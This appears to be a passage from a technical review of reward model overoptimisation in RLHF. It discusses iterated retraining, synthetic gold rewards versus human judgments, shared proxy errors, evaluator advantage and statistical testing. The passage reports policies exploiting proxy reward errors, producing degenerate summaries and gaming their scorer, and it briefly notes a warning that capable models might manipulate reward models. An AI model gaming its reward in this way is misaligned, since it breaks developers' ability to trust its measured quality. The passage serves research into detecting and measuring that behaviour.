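Correcting a shared error takes new information about the answers that the models overrate. Iterated retraining supplies it by collecting preferences on what the latest policy writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 million parameters and a policy of 410 million. Each round had the following steps:

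1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new proxy learned from these choices, either alone or together with those from earlier rounds.
4. PPO trained a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps, starting from either the original model or an already optimised policy.

Keeping all the data and restarting from the original model gave the best results. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, and the gold reward at a given KL rose. Beyond a KL of about 200 nats, the first round's gold score fell below zero, while fourth-round policies that restarted from the original model stayed above zero.

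Part of this improvement comes from having more comparisons, since the fourth proxy learned from four times as many as the first. But proxies that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so the source of the answers mattered too.

The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth. Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores. They first standardised both rewards so that a difference in units would not count as a disagreement. The mismatch between the distributions grew again at high KL in every round, fastest in the first. New comparisons improve the proxy on answers like those the last policy wrote, but further optimisation produces answers unlike them.

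Starting each round from the previous policy worked badly. Once a policy had overoptimised, it often did not recover even with a better proxy, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. These runs most closely resemble the repeated retraining that Gao and colleagues analysed, but they gained far less than predicted. But Wolf and colleagues ran each round long enough for the policy to overoptimise, and they recommend stopping earlier if the next round will start from the same policy.

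Averaging the scores of proxies from different rounds did no better than using the latest proxy alone. With proxies of 160 million parameters, however, the worst-case rule improved considerably and by the fourth round came close to the results from pooling all the data. These proxies were trained on different answers as well as with different seeds, so they probably shared fewer errors than the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles.

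## From a gold reward model to human judgments

A synthetic experiment shows how methods rank on a gold reward model. To conclude that people would rank them the same way, we need three more premises:

1. The gold model puts the policies in the same order as people would.
2. It still does so on text from heavily optimised policies.
3. Its errors are different from the proxy's.

Even if all three hold, the labels may not match what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their design doesn't cover this mismatch, only the one between the proxy and the labels. Labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match their intent. In one case, a robotic hand trained on human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball.

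### Agreement on answers and agreement on policies

Researchers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it ranks pairs of answers the same way people do. A fairly high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that the model will rank policies correctly, because that also depends on which answers the disagreements involve.

Suppose people prefer method A's answer to method B's on 55% of prompts, and a gold model agrees with people on 70% of prompts. If the gold model's errors are random, it scores A higher on 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3, or 52% of prompts. A still leads, but by less, so the lead reaches two standard errors at about 2,500 prompts instead of 400. Now suppose B writes longer answers and the gold model overrates length, so that all its errors fall on prompts where people prefer A. It then scores A higher on only 25% of prompts, although it still agrees with people on 70%.

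People also disagree with one another. Fang and colleagues trained on datasets with several votes per comparison, and the votes were split on a substantial fraction of comparisons. A gold model that gives each answer a single score can't represent such a split, so the order people would choose may depend on who is asked.

### Text from heavily optimised policies

A gold model may be accurate on ordinary answers but inaccurate on the strange text that optimisation produces. The Dr.GRPO summarisation runs of Ono and colleagues continued well past 100 nats, and few answers in any preference dataset resemble the output of a policy optimised that far.

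Ono and colleagues print summaries of one Reddit post, in which a 17-year-old asks how to let down a girl he has led on. Their gold model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, gave the human-written summary −0.44 and the summary from SignCert-PO −1.31. The summary from a policy trained on an ensemble of reward models mostly repeated the word "help", and the gold model correctly gave it a much lower score, −16.62.

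The gold model's scores were less convincing for the summaries in between. Dr.GRPO produced a string of fragments separated by slashes and scored −8.56. BSPO produced mostly readable sentences that explain the boy's problem, followed by repeated requests for advice, and scored −8.75. Many readers would probably prefer BSPO's summary. One post can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a gold model can detect a collapse and still rank damaged answers unreliably.

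Gao and colleagues also warned that more capable models might actively manipulate a reward model. They didn't expect their own models to be able to do this, but said their scaling laws might no longer hold once models can.

### Errors that the proxy and the gold model share

Gao and colleagues also warned that findings from their synthetic setting might not transfer to real ones because reward models are substantially correlated with each other. They built the gold model and all the proxies on GPT-3 models. A proxy may learn the preferences of a similar model more easily than those of people, so the experiment may understate overoptimisation.

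For example, let H be the human value of an answer, H + c the gold reward, and H + c + e the proxy reward. The proxy includes the gold model's error c because it was trained on the gold model's labels, and it adds its own error e. Suppose H, c and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. When a method such as best-of-n selects on the proxy, each unit of proxy gain brings 0.75 units of gold gain but only 0.5 units of human gain. Measured against the gold reward, a quarter of the proxy gain would appear to be error, although the true share is half.

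The shared part can also change a ranking. Take two methods at the same KL, with these invented gains:

| Method | Gain in H | Gain in c | Gain in e | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Method A's lead over method B on the proxy reward could carry over in full to the gold reward even though people would prefer B. In a synthetic experiment, this would count as a success for the proxy.

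Even models from different developers could plausibly share such errors. Duan and colleagues note that reward models often overemphasise length, phrasing and style, which are easy to optimise. Two models trained on different datasets can both learn to reward length if longer answers tend to be preferred in both datasets.

### The same policies under different gold standards

Some of these experiments use reward models of 6 to 70 billion parameters as the gold standard, and others use general language models such as GPT-4.1 Nano, so a method's lead in one paper isn't directly comparable with a lead in another. Scoring the same policies with several gold standards is more informative.

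Ono and colleagues did this for their Pythia 1B summarisation policies. They added GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemma 3 27B as judges. Gemma belongs to a different model family from the policies, the proxies and the other judges. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries.

| Method | Skywork 8B | GPT-4.1 Nano | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 78.5% | 43.7% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | not scored | 25.1% |
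| BSPO | 40.4% | not scored | 21.9% |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0% | 28.6% | 13.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | not scored | 3.5% |

The methods rank in the same order under every judge. SignCert-PO leads Dr.GRPO by 30 to 50 points, so its lead doesn't depend on using Skywork as the judge. AdvPO's lead over BSPO is less certain. Based on the variation between three training runs of each method, it is about four standard errors under Skywork but only about 1.3 under Gemma.

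Two gold standards rank the methods differently in an experiment on decoding, the step in which a model turns its probabilities into text. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) propose a method, AAD, that uses both a DPO-trained model and the reference model from before DPO. At each step, AAD keeps only the tokens (words or word pieces) that are at least a tenth as likely as the top choice under the DPO model. From these, it picks the token whose probability DPO training raised by the largest factor.

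AAD was compared with four alternatives. Two use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, one with the reference model and the other with the DPO model. The third, Best-of-2, draws its answers from the DPO model. The fourth is a form of emulated fine-tuning that, like AAD, uses both models' probabilities to guide the choice of tokens.

The results below are for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Nectar preference dataset. Starling is a reward model also trained on Nectar. GPT-4 judged answers to prompts from the same benchmark, AlpacaEval.

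| AAD against | AAD's win rate, Starling | AAD's win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, reference model | 93% | 52% |
| Greedy, DPO model | 84% | 44% |
| Best-of-2 | 70% | 48% |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 58% | 44% |

AAD beats every alternative according to Starling but loses to three of the four according to GPT-4. If GPT-4 judged all 805 prompts in the benchmark, a win rate of 44% is more than three standard errors below a tie, though 48% is only about one. Shared training data may explain the difference. AAD follows preferences that the model learned from Nectar, and Starling also learned from Nectar, so a quirk of that dataset would help AAD with Starling but not with GPT-4.

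Such disagreement was uncommon. With Skywork training data, GPT-4 preferred AAD to each alternative on at least 65% of prompts for all four models in the study.

### Evaluator advantage

A method has an evaluator advantage if it uses the judge that later scores it, or a closely related judge. In one test, Berdoz and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by using the oracle, their name for the gold reward model, both to select answers in best-of-n and to score the selected answers.

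Selecting with the judge raises the score partly by finding better answers and partly by finding answers that this judge overrates. Suppose a judge's score is the human value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with variance 1. Best-of-8 then gives the following gains, depending on which reward model selects the answer.

| Selecting model | Gain in the judge's score | Gain in human value |
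|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| A separate model with equally large errors | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| A separate model with half the error variance | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The first two models select equally good answers, but on the judge's score, the judge's own selection appears twice as good. The most accurate model selects the best answers but does clearly worse on that score. All three methods have the same KL, so plotting reward against KL wouldn't reveal the problem.

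This bias in the selection step worked against AAD, so it does not explain AAD's lead on Nectar and the Argilla dataset, where even best-of-50 with the oracle fell short. On the Skywork data, best-of-4 with the oracle matched AAD but took roughly twice as much computation.

For the main comparison, Berdoz and colleagues gave best-of-2 a separate reward model, the picker. They trained the picker and the DPO model on 10% of the training data. For four of the six datasets, the oracle was trained on the full training data, including that 10%. On these datasets, the picker judged about 62% to 83% of held-out pairs correctly, and the oracle about 70% to 92%. Using a separate picker removes the direct advantage, but the picker, the DPO model and the oracle can still share errors that come from the data.

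Tuning can create a smaller advantage. Ono and colleagues tried up to six values of a setting and chose each method's settings by gold win rate on the same prompts they used for the final results. With 512 prompts, the best of six equally good settings would look at most about three points better than it is, and less if the errors are correlated across settings. This could explain a two-point lead, but not a 39-point one.

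Additional labels can have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues added quality labels from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek language models, and used UltraRM for the gold scores. If Skywork and UltraRM overrate the same answers, the labels give the new method information about these errors, which the baselines have to find without the labels. The gain also appeared with labels from DeepSeek, so errors shared only by Skywork and UltraRM can't explain all of it.

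### How people ranked the methods

The human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020 are still the most direct evidence that people can reject outputs that a proxy scores highly. But their experiment varied the amount of optimisation for one method and did not compare two methods at the same KL.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al.) compares summaries from DPO and PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the same kind of comparison, the method it ranked first depended on the prompt. It preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary was better, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for conciseness.

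GPT-4 agreed with people on individual pairs slightly more often with the simple prompt (70%) than with the other prompt (67%), but it ranked the methods in the same order as people only with the other prompt. Agreement on individual pairs was therefore a poor guide to which prompt would reproduce people's ranking of the methods.

Berdoz and colleagues ran a more recent human study, with 40 raters and 502 judgments, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Skywork data. The table shows the raters' preferences alongside the scores from the Skywork oracle and GPT-4 for the same model size and training data. The last column uses the Elo system, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

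| Method | Mean Skywork reward | AAD's win rate, Skywork | AAD's win rate, GPT-4 | AAD's win rate, people | Elo, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAD | 13.71 | – | – | – | 1610 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 10.03 | 68% | 73% | 70.8% | 1513 |
| Best-of-2 | 9.04 | 74% | 75% | 73.5% | 1416 |
| Greedy, DPO model | 8.45 | 72% | 76% | 58.7% | 1524 |
| Greedy, reference model | 7.93 | 74% | 77% | 71.7% | 1436 |

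AAD ranks first both in the human judgments and on the oracle's mean Skywork reward. Best-of-2 falls from third on the Skywork reward to last in the human judgments, while greedy decoding with the DPO model rises from fourth to second. The two rankings differ on three of the ten pairs of methods.

Two of these reversals are small, with Elo gaps that correspond to win rates of 52% and 53%. The largest is between best-of-2 and greedy DPO, where the ratings imply that people would prefer greedy DPO about 65% of the time. Part of this reversal may come from comparing mean rewards with preferences. By the Skywork oracle's scores, greedy DPO also has a slightly higher win rate against AAD than best-of-2 does.

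Sampling may also have hurt best-of-2, which draws tokens at random while the other methods choose them deterministically. Picking the better of two random answers may not make up for the quality lost through sampling. For the smallest model trained on the same data, best-of-2 got a lower oracle score than greedy decoding with the reference model (−5.18 against −4.41).

The study is too small to rank methods that perform similarly, and it reports no margins of error. If the judgments were spread evenly over the ten pairs, each pair had about 50, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. AAD's lead over best-of-2 would then be clear, but its 58.7% against greedy DPO would be compatible with a tie.

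None of these three studies compares proxy, gold and human rankings of the same methods at equal KL. Stiennon and colleagues report proxy scores and human judgments, but for only one method. Rafailov and colleagues compare DPO and PPO without a common proxy. Berdoz and colleagues report gold scores and human preferences, but not how the picker would have ranked the five methods or how far each moved from the reference policy.

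### What synthetic gold rewards can establish

The best argument for synthetic gold rewards is that they make it practical to measure whole curves. Estimating one win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 human judgments. Comparing two methods at ten values of KL with three proxies requires 60 such estimates, or 150,000 judgments, about 300 times as many as in the AAD study. Gao and colleagues needed even more measurements to fit formulas to the curves. A fixed gold model also gives the same answer the same score every time, so other researchers can repeat the experiment exactly.

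In a synthetic experiment, the true reward is also known, because the gold model produced the labels that the proxy learned from. If a proxy lead reverses there, it can't be due to careless or inconsistent labellers. Such a reversal disproves the claim that a lead on a learned proxy always carries over to the preferences behind its labels, whether or not people share those preferences. Gao and colleagues also saw visually similar curves on WebGPT, a task in which a model answers questions using web pages.

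The best argument against synthetic gold rewards is that a successful test is much weaker evidence than a failed one. A lead may carry over simply because the gold model shares the proxy's errors. The experiment also doesn't measure how the gold model differs from people, and the AAD study suggests that this difference can be large enough to change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

Synthetic rewards therefore work well for studying how reversals arise and which methods collapse, but much less well for choosing between two methods that differ by a few points, a choice developers often have to make.

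### What a sound test reports

A sound test compares two methods that optimise the same proxy and reports the proxy and gold rewards at each KL. It also needs several gold standards. One can be the model that labelled the data, since it defines the truth in the experiment. Another should come from a different model family and be trained on different data. Human raters can then judge a smaller number of policies, chosen in advance. The most useful policies to judge are those where the two methods are close, those where the gold standards disagree, and those at high KL, where a gold model is least reliable.

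Both methods should answer the same prompts, because some prompts get higher scores than others whichever method answers them. If each method's scores have standard deviation σ and the two methods' scores on the same prompt have correlation ρ, the standard error of the difference over n prompts is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a paired test needs only a fifth as many prompts as one that uses separate prompts for each method.

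More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs, so the whole procedure needs to be repeated with several random seeds. In their main experiments with the smaller models, Ono and colleagues ran every stage three times, including the initial fine-tuning, preference data sampling and proxy training. The standard deviation of Dr.GRPO's win rate was still 5.4 points for Pythia 1B. For Pythia 2.8B, SignCert-PO averaged 72.0% with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and AdvPO reached 69.1% in a single run, so the gap is too small to rank the two methods.

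A claim of dominance covers a whole range of KL, so its margin of error must do so as well. With separate 95% intervals at 20 independent points, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. Neighbouring points on a curve are usually correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the problem. A band for the whole curve can be computed by resampling:

1. Draw a new set of prompts at random, with replacement, from the original prompts, and draw training runs in the same way.
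2. Recalculate the difference between the two methods' curves at every KL.
3. Record the largest deviation from the original difference anywhere on the range, measured in standard errors.
4. Repeat this many times and make the band wide enough to cover 95% of the recorded deviations.

With only three runs per method, such a band is rough. A method's lead is secure over the whole range only if the band stays above zero throughout.

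Finally, researchers should choose the stopping rule before they see the gold scores. Ono and colleagues compared Dr.GRPO with DPO on summaries from Pythia 1B. DPO had the higher win rate at the end of training (49.2% against 21.0%), but Dr.GRPO had the higher win rate at each method's best checkpoint (55.8% against 52.3%). Anyone who chose the stopping rule afterwards could have declared either method the winner. If the rule uses gold scores, researchers should apply it to one set of prompts and report the results on another.
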